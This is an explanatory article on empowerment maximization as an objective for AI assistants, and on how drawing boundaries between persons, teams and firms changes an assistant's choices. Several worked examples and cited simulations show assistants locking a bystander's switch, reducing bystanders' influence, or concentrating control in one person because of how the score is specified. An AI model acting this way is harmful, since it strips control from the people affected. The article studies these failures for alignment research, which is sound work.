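# Where an AI draws the boundaries between agents, and how that changes whose control it counts

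## What does an empowerment maximizer measure, and why must it separate one agent from the next?

In artificial intelligence and robotics, empowerment is a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will later observe. It is measured in bits and corresponds roughly to the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent could bring about by acting. An agent whose every action leads to the same observation has an empowerment of zero, and the value rises with the number of outcomes the agent can reliably choose between. Researchers first proposed the measure as a motive for simulated organisms and robots, which would act to keep their own options open. Later work turned it into an objective for assistants. An empowerment maximizer, in this later sense, is an AI that acts to raise the empowerment of someone else, usually one or more humans.

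An AI computes empowerment from a world model, its internal model of states, actions and their consequences. The computation first requires a choice of which variables in that model are the agent's actions and which are its observations. The choice seems obvious for one person in an empty room. It is less obvious for a person who does most things through a phone, or for two people who run a shop together, and the score can depend heavily on this choice.

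### The definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the concept of empowerment in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, where they looked for a single utility function that would suit any organism. They observed that animals strive for dominance, that people and states strive for money and power, and that players of the board game Reversi do well to seek positions that leave them many moves. In each case, they strive for situations in which they could do many different things if they wanted to.

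To turn this into a number, they used information theory, the mathematics of communication that goes back to Claude Shannon. It describes a sender, a receiver and a channel between them that may garble the signal. Mutual information is how much the received signal reduces, on average, the receiver's uncertainty about the sent one. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty removed by answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Mutual information depends partly on how the sender uses the channel, since a sender who always transmits the same signal conveys no information, even over a perfect line. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any pattern of sending could achieve, so it depends only on the channel.

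Klyubin and colleagues apply this to a single agent, which sends by acting and receives by sensing, with the world as the channel between the two. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, from a sequence of n actions to the sensor reading that follows them:

E = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) · p(s|a) · log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ]

Here a is a sequence of n actions and s is a possible sensor reading after the last of them. The probability of that reading after that sequence is p(s|a), and the probability that the agent picks the sequence is p(a). The term p(s) is the probability of the reading averaged over all the sequences the agent might pick, and the sum runs over every pair of sequence and reading. If the actions make no difference to the reading, the fraction is always 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the agent's empowerment is 0.

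Suppose a person stands in a corridor with four doors, each opening on a different room, and will see which room they enter. If they choose each door with equal probability, seeing the room identifies one of four equally likely doors, which is as much information as the answers to two yes-or-no questions. Their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Now suppose two of the doors open on the same room, so the person cannot tell afterwards which of the two they used. Choosing all four doors equally often would yield only 1.5 bits, because they would enter the shared room half the time. They get the most information by making all three rooms equally likely, which means taking each of the other two doors a third of the time and splitting the remaining third between the two doors to the shared room. Their empowerment is then log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

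The corridor follows a general rule that Salge, Glackin and Polani derive from the formula in *Empowerment* (2013). In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Chance lowers empowerment. If the first two doors led at random to room one or room two, and the other two at random to room three or room four, the person could still end up in any of the four rooms but would control only which pair, so their empowerment would be 1 bit.

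Most agents act more than once, so whoever computes the score must choose how many actions to consider, which is called the horizon. Klyubin and colleagues place an agent on an endless grid, where it senses its own position and can step to a neighbouring square or stay put. One step gives it five reachable squares and 2.32 bits, and five steps give it 61 squares and 5.93 bits. The choice of horizon also affects behaviour. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, point out that a robot with a short horizon would keep a person from falling into a pit, but would need a vastly longer one to recognize the value of something unpleasant now but useful in the long run.

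The score also depends on what an agent could do rather than what it does. An agent might score higher at the edge of a cliff, since jumping is one more option, but never jump, because it would have fewer options at the bottom. The probabilities p(a) that achieve the maximum are used only to compute the score of a situation, not to choose the agent's next action.

### From an agent's own options to someone else's

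The formula allows one agent to act to raise another agent's score. Salge and Polani wanted a general rule for robots that work among people, and they doubted that robots could follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which depend on words such as "harm". They therefore put the human's actuators and sensors into the formula and let the robot choose its own actions to raise the result. In one of their simulations, a laser beam bars a person's way, and the robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. The robot has no explicit instruction to do this, but the person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, and low when it stands right beside the person and obstructs them.

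The main attraction of this approach is that the assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants. The usual alternative, inferring the goal from the person's behaviour, fails if the person acts erratically or if the true goal is missing from the list of candidates. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a robot that operates four doors, A to D. The person wants to go through C, but the robot wrongly infers B and leaves C shut. A robot that raises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It gains nothing by opening the others, since A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. Counting only the places beyond the doors, the person's empowerment is 1 bit whether the robot opens just B and C or all four doors.

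Du and colleagues also compared inferring a person's goal with maximizing the person's empowerment. In their grid simulation, heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person on all four sides, and only the robot could move them. When the robot inferred the goal from a list of two candidates that included the right one, the person always reached it, in 2.57 steps on average. The success rate fell to 50% when the list included every square, and was 55% when a short list lacked the true goal, because the robot sometimes pushed a block onto the goal square. The robot that maximized empowerment succeeded in all trials but needed 4.8 steps. Maximizing empowerment therefore seems to protect against misreading people, but it is slower, and it is the worse method when the goals are few and known.

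Empowerment can be computed exactly only in small worlds, so later systems approximate it. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, drop the maximum and measure the mutual information between the actions the human tends to take and the states that follow, which they call effective empowerment. Their assistant did better than a random one in three kitchens of the cooperative game Overcooked, with simulated partners. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tested the idea with real programmers. They trained a language model to write the predictable stretch of a program and stop where the continuation becomes hard to predict, leaving the decision to the human. In a study of 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. The training relies on a language model's estimate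 of how predictable the text is, so the result supports the general idea more than it supports the formula.

People don't always want more options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then choose among far fewer holiday destinations; an assistant should not stand in their way. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) replaces channel capacity with a measure of the goals a person can attain. Like channel capacity, this measure has to be defined for a particular person.

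### Where the boundary comes in

The empowerment formula needs a list of actuators, the variables that count as the agent's actions, and a list of sensors, the variables that count as its observations. The physics of a situation doesn't determine either list. Klyubin and colleagues divide the modelled world into the sensor, the actuator and "the rest of the system". Choosing which variables belong to the first two draws a boundary around an agent, and everything else becomes environment, including other people. For instance, when Salge and Polani compute the robot's own empowerment, they treat the human as part of the rest of the system.

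The laws by which a world changes don't label which variables belong to an agent. A model of a kitchen may contain the positions of a hand, a knife, an onion and a robot arm, together with the rules that link them, and one can calculate the channel capacity between any of these variables and any later ones. One could also calculate it between the level of a river and a gauge downstream. The result would be valid, but hardly anyone would conclude that the river has options. This problem comes from the measure's main strength, its generality. Salge and colleagues note that the same formalism covers money in a bank account, status in a group of chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium, but that it needs a clear interface between agent and world before anyone can compute it.

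An experiment by Klyubin and colleagues shows how the sensor list affects empowerment. They put a box on the endless grid described above and let the agent push it. If the sensor reports only the agent's own position, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits on every square, as though there were no box. If the sensor also reports the box's position, empowerment ranges from 5.93 to 7.79 bits and rises as the agent gets closer to the box. The world and the available moves are the same, yet only the second score gives an agent that maximizes it a reason to move, and that agent will head for the box. In the corridor, if a phone that logs every door the person uses counts as one of their sensors, the twin doors become distinguishable again and the score rises from 1.58 bits back to 2.

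Actuators matter at least as much. Suppose a person uses a powered wheelchair that can reach four rooms, and the cable between the joystick and the motor has broken. If the boundary is at the person's hand, their empowerment is zero, and an assistant that mends the cable raises it to 2 bits. If the chair counts as part of the person, so that the motor is the actuator, the score is 2 bits both before and after the repair, and the assistant has no reason to mend the cable. The maximum over p(a) assumes that the actuator can be set freely, so faults upstream of it don't affect the score.

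For a person alone with a robot, the human body arguably gives a good enough boundary, with muscles for acting and sense organs for observing. But designers already draw the boundary elsewhere when it suits the task. Ellis and colleagues define the programmer's actions as accepting a suggestion, rejecting it or finishing, along with the next piece of text typed, and they define the state as the text of the program. That boundary is sensible for a coding assistant, but it leaves out the colleague who has to maintain the code. The mathematics also allows one agent to span several bodies. Salge and colleagues note that several actuators, even independent ones, can always be combined into a single actuator variable. They have the limbs of one agent in mind, but the same step would merge the hands of two people. The two people's joint empowerment would then be calculated as if a single unit chose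 all their actions together.

How an assistant separates agents determines who benefits from its help. Salge and Polani write that before a robot can compute anything, it must identify the human in its surroundings, the actions open to that human, and how the human perceives the world, which they call "not a trivial problem". Myers and colleagues assume that the assistant can observe the human's actions, and they regard inferring those actions automatically as an open problem. They also ask whom an assistant should empower. Their own model has one human, which they note amounts to empowering everyone other than the assistant as though they were one agent.

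When a model includes several people, their interests can diverge because control over a shared part of the world is limited. If one agent fully determines a variable, another has no control over it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant can reduce a bystander's influence while helping its user. Models with only one assistant and one user cannot represent this effect.

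Whose options the AI enlarges depends on where the boundary between agents is drawn, and there are three ways to draw it. The first is to search the world model for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside, and to place the agent's edge there. The second is to use causal discovery, changing the consequences of actions and observing what adapts, to find out which variables are decisions and whose they are. The third is for the designers to name the agents in advance, together with their actions and observations, as they did for every assistant described above.

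## How do the score and the AI's choice change when the unit is a person, a team or a firm?

An AI that counts people one by one can prefer a different action from an AI that counts the same people as a team, even if both use the same world model and the same formula. The list of units determines whose actions the AI pools into a single choice. The AI treats everyone else as part of the environment, but their actions still affect what the unit observes, so the AI needs some model of them before it can compute a score.

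The small examples below are illustrations, with bit counts calculated from the empowerment formula. Figures credited to a researcher come from published work.

### Two people and one lamp

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a switch with positions 0 and 1. They set their switches at the same moment, and a lamp they can both see lights if the positions differ. If the AI counts Ana and Ben as one unit, the unit has four possible actions and two distinguishable outcomes, so its joint empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

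If the AI counts Ana alone, her score depends on what it assumes about Ben. If it models Ben's choice as a fair coin toss, the lamp lights half the time whether Ana picks 0 or 1, so her empowerment is 0 bits. By the same reasoning, Ben's is also 0. If the AI instead treats Ben's choice as known, Ana controls the lamp. When Ben has picked 0, it lights only if she picks 1, and when he has picked 1, it lights only if she picks 0. Her empowerment is then 1 bit.

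Ana's score can also fall between 0 and 1 bit. If Ben picks 1 nine times out of ten and the AI knows only that, she has about 0.53 bits. In general, her score is 1 bit minus the AI's uncertainty about Ben's choice, measured in bits.

The separate scores therefore add up to 0 bits if the AI treats the other person's choice as a coin flip, and to 2 bits if it treats that choice as known. The lamp has only two states, so it can carry only 1 bit, and neither sum matches what Ana and Ben can do together.

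Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, analysed the general form of this case. He modelled two agents acting on the same environment as a multiple-access channel, the information-theoretic model of several senders who share one receiver. The lamp corresponds to his XOR channel, named after the logical operation "exclusive or". He split the information that two senders transmit together into what each sends alone and a remainder, which he called synergy. If both senders in the XOR channel choose independently and at random, each contributes 0 bits alone and the synergy is 1 bit, so all the control over the lamp belongs to the pair.

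Suppose an AI assistant can lock Ben's switch at 0. If it counts only Ana and models Ben as a coin, locking the switch raises her score from 0 to 1 bit, so the AI locks it. If it counts only Ana but treats Ben's choice as known, her score is 1 bit whether or not the switch is locked, so the AI has no reason to lock it. If it counts the pair as one unit, the score is also 1 bit either way, because Ana's switch alone can produce both outcomes. The AI then has no reason to lock Ben's switch or to leave it free.

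An AI that adds up the two separate scores doesn't necessarily protect Ben either. If it treats each person's choice as a coin flip from the other's point of view, locking Ben's switch raises the sum from 0 bits to 1. If it treats each person's choice as known to the other, locking the switch lowers the sum from 2 bits to 1. The AI has a reason to leave Ben's switch alone only in this last case, where the initial sum of 2 bits is twice what the lamp can carry.

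A unit's score depends on what it can observe as well as what it can do. If Ana has the only switch but cannot see the lamp, and Ben can see the lamp but has no switch, each of them has 0 bits. Counted as a pair, they have 1 bit, because the pair can both see the lamp and switch it. If the two never speak, it is hard to say who has that control.

### Four switches or one dial

With more people, the choice of unit can decide which device an AI installs. Suppose an AI can give a firm's four employees either of two devices. One is a panel where each employee has a switch that controls a separate light. The other is a single dial. Each employee types a whole number from 0 to 31, and the dial shows the remainder when the sum is divided by 32. If they type 10, 20, 5 and 3, the sum is 38 and the dial shows 6.

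One employee can switch one light on or off, whatever the others do, which gives a score of 1 bit. Two employees together can produce four patterns of lights, or 2 bits, and all four can produce sixteen patterns, or 4 bits.

The dial has 32 positions, and the four employees together can produce any of them, so the firm as one unit has log₂ 32 = 5 bits. If the unit is one employee and the AI models the other three numbers as uniformly random, the sum of those three is equally likely to leave any remainder. Adding the employee's own number shifts every remainder by the same amount, so all 32 positions are equally likely whatever the employee types, and the score is 0 bits. A pair or a group of three also has 0 bits, because one uniformly random number from outside the group is enough to make every position equally likely.

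The scores, in bits for each unit, are as follows.

| What the AI counts as one unit | Switches | Dial, if the others' numbers are random | Dial, if the others' numbers are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| A pair | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| The whole firm | 4 | 5 | 5 |

An AI that counts the firm as one agent installs the dial, because 5 bits is more than 4. An AI that counts persons or pairs as agents, and models everyone else as random, installs the switches. The employees, devices and formula are the same in both cases.

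The right-hand column shows that the score and the AI's choice depend on what the AI knows about the other employees as well as on the unit. If the AI knows what the other three will type, one employee can move the dial to any position and has 5 bits of control. An AI that counts persons on this assumption would install the dial after all. By adding up the four scores, it would credit the employees with 20 bits of control over a device that can show only 5 bits. The total is too high because each employee could set the dial only if the others' entries stayed fixed, so they could not all set it at once.

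The intermediate cases follow the same rule as the lamp. An employee's score is 5 bits minus the AI's uncertainty about the sum of the other three numbers. If each of the other three types only 0 or 1, at random, that uncertainty is about 1.81 bits and the employee scores about 3.19 bits. The dial gives one person a higher score than the switch whenever the uncertainty is below 4 bits, as it is here. So two AIs that both treat each person as the unit can choose different devices if they disagree about how predictable colleagues are.

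The employees can use the firm's 5 bits of empowerment only if they can coordinate. If they can talk, they can agree on a position and on who types what, and the dial gives them more outcomes than the switches do. If they can't, nobody controls the dial, and the AI has replaced four working switches with a dial that shows random numbers. The score is the same in both cases, because joint empowerment measures what the members could bring about if they acted together, whether or not they ever do. One person's score also measures what the person could do rather than what they do, but the gap is wider for a group, because reaching the maximum may require an agreement that no member can bring about alone.

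It is also doubtful that the firm has any use for the extra outcomes. A dial with 16 positions would tie with the switches at 4 bits, and one with 17 would score higher, even if the employees only wanted two of the positions. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that this problem can be arbitrarily large for a single human. In their example, the human has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can either make a board of seven switches respond to the human while blocking all progress towards the goals, or freeze the board and let the human reach any goal. The first option scores 9 bits and the second about 3.7, so a robot that maximizes channel capacity makes the board respond, and the human reaches none of the goals. Counting a group as one unit can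 make this problem worse, since combinations of several people's actions produce many more outcomes than any of them has a reason to want.

There is nevertheless a good argument for counting groups, because people can do some things only together, and an AI that counts persons undervalues those things. Suppose a safe opens only if two people turn their keys at the same time. As a pair they have 1 bit. Alone, with the other modelled as a coin flip, each has about 0.32 bits, because turning a key opens the safe only half the time. Their scores add up to about 0.64 bits. If the AI replaces the lock with one that needs a single key and gives that key to one of them, that person has 1 bit and the other has 0, so the sum rises to 1. An AI that adds up personal scores would therefore remove the need for a second key, even though that requirement may be there to protect the two people from each other.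 An AI that counts the pair would be indifferent, because both safes give the pair 1 bit.

### One boss with all the switches

Suppose the AI now connects all four of the firm's switches to the boss's desk. The boss can produce all sixteen patterns of lights and has 4 bits. The other three employees can no longer change the lights and have 0 bits each.

The firm, counted as one unit, has 4 bits both before and after the change. The sum over the four people is also 4 both times, first as 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 and then as 4 + 0 + 0 + 0. If the AI counts pairs, the pair that includes the boss has 4 bits after the change and the other pair has none, so the total is still 4. An AI that maximizes any of these totals has no preference between four people with a switch each and one person who controls all four switches.

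A small advantage would break the tie. If central wiring made it possible to add a fifth light, the firm's score and the sum of the individual scores would both be 5 bits with the boss controlling all the switches and 4 bits otherwise, so the AI would move them to the boss's desk. An aggregate that penalizes inequality could reverse this, but the designers would have to choose to use one.

The dial's score for one person depends on how the AI models the others, so a better model could correct it. In the boss example, the three employees have no working switch whatever the AI assumes about other actors, and each person's score is correct. The AI loses track of who has control when it adds up the scores or merges the people into a firm.

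Something similar happens in simulation. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated a flock of 100 agents that move at constant speed and can steer. They designated one agent as the leader and made all the others steer so as to raise the leader's empowerment, measured as its control over its own heading. The leader's empowerment rose, and the other agents lined up with one another while the leader moved in the opposite direction. Shah and colleagues describe the flock as sacrificing its directional freedom. This case is extreme because the objective counted only one agent, but it shows that control can become concentrated, as in the boss example, without a malicious AI or a dominant agent if the score leaves out the helpers' options.

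### Noise, known quantities or partners

All these results depend on how the AI models the people outside the unit it is scoring, which the formula does not specify. The AI can treat those people as noise, treat their actions as known, or assume that they coordinate with the unit. Published methods differ in which of these assumptions they use, and some use more than one.

Capdepuy distinguished a channel's joint capacity, where the senders may correlate their actions, from its total capacity, where each must choose independently. In one of his channels, two agents each pick 0 or 1. If they agree, the output is the number they both picked, and if they disagree, it is random. The joint capacity is 1 bit, which the agents reach by always agreeing. The total capacity is 0.5 bits. When both agents send information at the same time without coordination, each can send only about 0.19 bits. The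 score for the same two agents and channel is therefore about 0.19, 0.5 or 1 bit, depending on whether the unit is an individual, an uncoordinated pair or a coordinated pair.

Coordination doesn't always help. Capdepuy calls separate switches a non-interfering channel, because each person's action shows up in its own part of the result. If two people each have a switch and agree always to copy one another, they can produce only two patterns instead of four, and their control falls from 2 bits to 1. In the XOR channel, the pair can reach the full 1 bit without coordination, but coordination lets them share it. If a signal they can both see sets whose turn it is, one holds still while the other acts, and each has half a bit on average. Capdepuy also sampled many channels with two agents, two actions each and four outcomes, and never found one in which coordination more than doubled the capacity.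 He conjectured that doubling is the general limit for such channels but could not prove it.

His results on who benefits from coordination are the most relevant to the choice of unit. In the channels he examined, coordination could raise what two agents transmitted together, but not the maximum of what they transmitted separately. The gain came from synergy and from information in the signal they shared. He remarks that these gains are of no use to the agents individually, but would count if one regarded the pair as "two actuators of the same agent". Whether coordination makes anyone more powerful therefore depends on whether the pair is treated as one agent or two, even though the channel is the same in both cases.

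van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, took the coordinated view as a practical measure. They trained groups of artificial agents to cooperate and found that such agents can come to rely on their partners behaving in a fixed way. To make the agents more responsive, they wanted to reward each agent for being influenced by every other. This required a score for each pair, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents. They replaced the pairwise scores with joint empowerment, the channel capacity from the actions of all agents together to the next state, whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of agents. They added it to the reward for the task.

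Van der Heiden and colleagues describe joint empowerment as the collective empowerment of the agents "if seen as a single organism", and note that it is an upper bound on the empowerment of each member. This is reasonable in their setting because the agents share a single reward. The employees of a firm do not, and an upper bound gives little information about how much empowerment each of them has. For example, replacing the switches with the dial raises joint empowerment from 4 bits to 5, but lowers each person's own score from 1 bit to 0 if the others' numbers are random.

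The term "joint empowerment" has since acquired another meaning. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* credits joint empowerment to van der Heiden and colleagues but defines it as the sum of the user's and the bystander's individual scores. In the lamp example, with the other person modelled as a coin, the original definition gives 1 bit and the sum gives 0. A designer who reads that an assistant "maximizes joint empowerment" therefore cannot tell which quantity it maximizes.

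Maximizing the sum did bring some benefit in that study's simulations, on small grids with movable boxes. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's influence in 106 of 110 layouts, compared with an assistant that moved at random. When the assistant maximized the sum instead, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. These results come from simulations with one bystander, equal weights and an assistant that knew which actions the bystander could take. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* notes that the last assumption may be unrealistic with many bystanders.

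To score one person, the same study's algorithm tries each of that person's actions in turn while everyone else moves at random. This assumption is why the dial scores 0 bits for a single employee. It may also have discouraged assistants from freezing the bystander in the grids, where some could do so for three steps. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of layouts when they could freeze the bystander and in 58% when they could not. For assistants that maximized the user's empowerment, the figures were 27% and 31%. The study's explanation is that an assistant that already expects the bystander to move at random has less reason to freeze them.

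This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by changing only the model of the bystander. The effect can also go the other way. In the lamp example, the AI has a reason to lock Ben's switch precisely because it models him as random. The difference probably depends on how much the other person's actions interfere. A bystander who wanders around a grid gets in the user's way only occasionally, whereas Ben's choice completely hides the effect of Ana's. When an AI models people as noise, the more they obscure the effects of its user's actions, the more reason it has to block theirs.

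Random movement is a crude model of the others, and a more careful one uses what they are likely to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study one human and one robot, and average over the robot's actions according to its actual policy before they compute the human's score. The robot then adds noise only to the extent that its own behaviour is random. This works well because the robot's policy is known. For other people, the AI would have to predict their behaviour, so a person's score would change whenever the AI's predictions about their colleagues improved, even if nothing else changed.

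Shah and colleagues model a group as an interference channel, in which each sender has its own receiver and the other senders' signals interfere with reception. Each agent's score is the capacity of the channel from its actions to its own later state, with the other agents' actions as noise. This noise has structure because it comes from agents who are also being scored, so the method computes all the scores together instead of fixing the others' behaviour in advance. It takes one agent at a time, holds the others fixed, and assigns that agent's limited budget of control effort to the movements whose effects stand out most clearly from the noise. It repeats this for each agent until nothing changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can improve its score by changing only its own behaviour.

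This makes the model of the other actors consistent, since it no longer treats the same person as choosing at random in one calculation and deliberately in the next. But it doesn't always yield a single answer. The lamp example has several equilibria. If Ben always picks 0 and Ana picks at random, she has 1 bit and he has 0 whatever he does, so neither can do better alone. With the roles reversed, Ben has the bit. If both pick at random, both have 0 bits, and again neither can do better alone. Shah and colleagues work with continuous movements, which they approximate with linear equations, and they cite conditions under which their computation reaches a unique equilibrium. Where those conditions fail, the AI would have to choose an equilibrium, and in the lamp example that choice decides which of the two people, if either, appears to be in control.

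Shah and colleagues also use a simpler assumption when the agents act. An agent chooses its next move to raise a score that treats the others as structured noise, but it makes that choice with the others' current actions held at zero. This practical shortcut is defensible for short time steps, though it means the method uses one model of the other agents to measure control and another to exercise it.

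Their experiments show what can happen when each agent is its own unit. In one, two agents could each turn the hinge of a hanging pendulum, and an elastic tendon joined the pendulums' tips. When both agents maximized their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger agent tended to hold its pendulum upright and constrain the weaker one. When their strengths were similar, both pendulums could reach the upright position, though each agent's empowerment was then generally lower than the levels reached when one dominated. In another experiment, a flock of 125 agents that maximized their own control over their headings split into two streams moving in opposite directions, whereas under ordinary flocking rules the agents converged on a common direction. The average empowerment of the split flock stayed well above that of the ordinary flock.

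In a less favourable case, Capdepuy put two agents in an environment with two states, in each of which one agent had most of the control over what happened next. When each agent maximized its own empowerment, the only stable pair of strategies was far from optimal, although many better pairs were available. If each employee in a firm had a personal assistant that counted only that employee's control, the assistants could end up with a similarly poor result. Counting the two agents as a single unit would remove the conflict from the calculation, but the boss example shows that it could do so by giving one of them everything.

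### A schedule that looks like a choice

A unit can also be too large because it includes something that none of its members controls. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) shows this with a toy system in which an outside schedule, represented by one bit, determines the next state of the environment, and the agent's actions have no effect. If the model includes the schedule in the environment, every action leads to the same distribution of outcomes, and the agent's empowerment is 0 bits. If the model wrongly includes the schedule among the agent's actions, the two values of the bit lead to two different outcomes, and the score rises to 1 bit even though the agent has no more control than before.

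Tsiokos also reports on a system that changes over time but has only one available action, so its empowerment is 0 bits over one, two and three steps. Both cases follow directly from the definition of channel capacity, so they don't depend on Tsiokos's broader theory of agents, and a single-author paper with a toy system is enough evidence for them. They are most useful for testing a scoring program, which should return zero for a system known to have no control.

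The mistake would be easy to make with a firm. Suppose a shop's shutters run on a timer that the landlord sets and the staff cannot change. If the AI's world model counts everything on the premises as part of the shop, it might include the timer among the shop's actuators, which would give the shop 1 bit of control over its shutters. Now suppose the AI could install a manual switch that overrides the timer. Under the correct model, the shop's control would rise from 0 bits to 1, so the AI would install the switch. Under the incorrect model, the shop's control would be 1 bit before and after, so the AI would not install it, just as it would leave the wheelchair's cable broken if the motor counted as part of the person.

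A larger unit can include more variables that someone else operates. A person's body contains few of them, but a firm has software that a supplier updates, deliveries that a contractor plans and accounts that a bank can freeze. These outsiders' actions all change what happens in the firm, and a model that identifies the firm by its address or assets could count them as the firm's own.

For the three employees without a working switch, the boss's decisions are an outside schedule, like the timer, because nothing the employees do affects the lights. When the AI counts the firm as one unit, it moves the boss's decisions from the employees' environment into the list of actions of a unit they belong to, and that unit's score rises from 0 to 4 bits. This is plainly an error with the timer, which nobody in the shop can set, but not in the same sense with the boss, a member of the firm who can set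 the switches. But if the AI then reports that the employees, as part of the firm, have 4 bits of control, it repeats the mistake it made with the timer. The capacity calculation doesn't reveal the mistake, because the formula takes the list of actions as given. To find out whether a particular person could have changed a variable's value, one has to look at what causes it.

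## Can a Markov blanket show where an agent ends?

An AI could try to find the edge of an agent in the statistics of its own world model, without anyone telling it which variables belong to whom. A thing counts as separate from its surroundings, on this approach, if every influence between its inside and the outside passes through a layer between them. A person's brain, for example, learns about a lamp only through the senses and changes the lamp only through the muscles. Statisticians call such a layer a Markov blanket. If the AI could find each agent's blanket, it would have the actions and observations to put into the empowerment formula.

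### The definition and a small test

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the concept in 1988 for Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables with an arrow from each variable to those that depend directly on it. In such a graph, the Markov blanket of a set of variables consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into the set), its children (the variables that its own arrows reach) and its co-parents (any other variables with arrows into those children). For anyone who knows the values in the blanket, the variables inside and outside are independent:

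p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) · p(outside | blanket)

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, illustrate Markov blankets with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement, and movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. A neighbour, John, phones the owner if he hears it, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent. The blanket of John's call is the alarm and his tinnitus. If the owner knows the state of both, learning about the burglar doesn't change the probability that John will call. The blanket of the movement is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge, which is included because it could also explain the alarm.

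A numerical example shows this independence. Suppose a bulb is on half the time, Ana's eye registers its state correctly nine times out of ten, and her belief matches what her eye registers nine times out of ten. Her belief then matches the bulb 82% of the time, and the two share about 0.32 bits of information. Once the eye's reading is fixed at "on", the probability that Ana believes the bulb is on is 0.9 whether or not it is. The four combinations of bulb and belief then have probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, each the product of the separate probabilities of the bulb's state and the belief. The shared information has fallen to 0, so the eye's reading is a blanket between the bulb and the belief.

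Co-parents are the less intuitive part of the definition. In the earlier example of two people and one lamp, the lamp lights if Ana's and Ben's switches are in different positions. If both choose at random, Ben's switch gives no information about Ana's. But once you know the lamp is lit, you can work out the position of Ana's switch from Ben's, so the two switches share 1 bit of information. The blanket for Ana's switch therefore has to include Ben's switch as well as the lamp.

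The neuroscientist Karl Friston turned this statistical tool into a theory of what separates one thing from another. *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (2019) assumes that a thing has internal states that are statistically separate from the external states around it. The blanket between them consists of active states, which external states don't influence, and sensory states, which internal states don't influence. For a person, the active states would be something like the muscles, and the sensory states something like the retina and skin.

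### From a blanket to an empowerment score

Friston's division fits the empowerment formula well. The active states would be the actuators, the sensory states would be the sensors, and everything else would be either the agent's interior or its environment.

Beck and Ramstead (2025) show in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* that one can calculate an agent's policy, the probability of each action given earlier observations, from the joint history of actions and observations at its blanket. Because the equations treat inside and outside symmetrically, one can also calculate the environment's "policy", the probability of each observation given earlier actions. The paper does not discuss empowerment, but this second probability has the same form as p(s|a) in the empowerment formula.

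Empowerment depends on what would happen if a person set their action freely, and a record of what they usually do can give the wrong answer unless it also accounts for what they saw beforehand. Suppose a person takes an umbrella only on mornings when the sky is dark. In the recorded data, rain is more likely on days when they take the umbrella, so a naive calculation would give them some control over the weather. The record also contains nothing about actions the person has never taken.

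Co-parents cause a different problem. Suppose the model has one chain from Ana's intention to her switch to the lamp, and another from Ben's intention to his switch to the same lamp. If only Ana's intention counts as internal, her blanket is her switch, which is the right actuator. But if her switch counts as part of her, like a prosthetic hand, her blanket consists of the lamp and Ben's switch. Under a rule that Friston used in an earlier simulation, blanket variables with external parents are sensory and the rest are active. Ben's switch would then count as one of Ana's sensors, although she can't see it, and the lamp as one of her actuators. Her empowerment would be 0 bits whatever Ben does, because the lamp has no effect on his switch.

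Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex to show the same fault. Neurons in a patient's spine make the leg kick, and either the patient's motor command or a doctor's hammer can activate them. If the motor command is the internal state, the hammer is its co-parent and so belongs to the patient's blanket as a sensory state. If the spinal neurons are internal instead, the blanket includes anyone else who might move the leg by kicking it. Dropping the co-parents avoids this, but then the boundary no longer rests on conditional independence.

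### Finding blankets in data

These examples start with a graph that somebody has already drawn. An AI observing a new environment would have to work out the boundaries from measurements.

A blanket can be hard to find because it may not show up in a snapshot. Suppose Ana saw the bulb a minute ago and has since closed her eyes. Her memory still carries information about the bulb, but the present state of her eyes does not, so her memory and the bulb look directly connected. Given the whole history of her eyes, the two are independent again. Beck and Ramstead make the general point that systems whose dynamics have a blanket usually don't have one in their long-run distribution of states, which some earlier methods used to look for blankets.

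Their own algorithm takes a record of many small elements over time, such as the positions of particles, and allows the boundary to move. It assumes that a few hidden large-scale variables drive all the elements, with one set for the environment and, for each object, one set for its boundary and one for its inside. The environment's variables and an object's inside variables can influence each other only through the boundary's variables. At every moment, each element has a label (environment, boundary or inside) that determines which set of variables drives it. Labels can change, so an object can travel or exchange matter with its surroundings, but an element can't go from inside to environment without first being part of the boundary.

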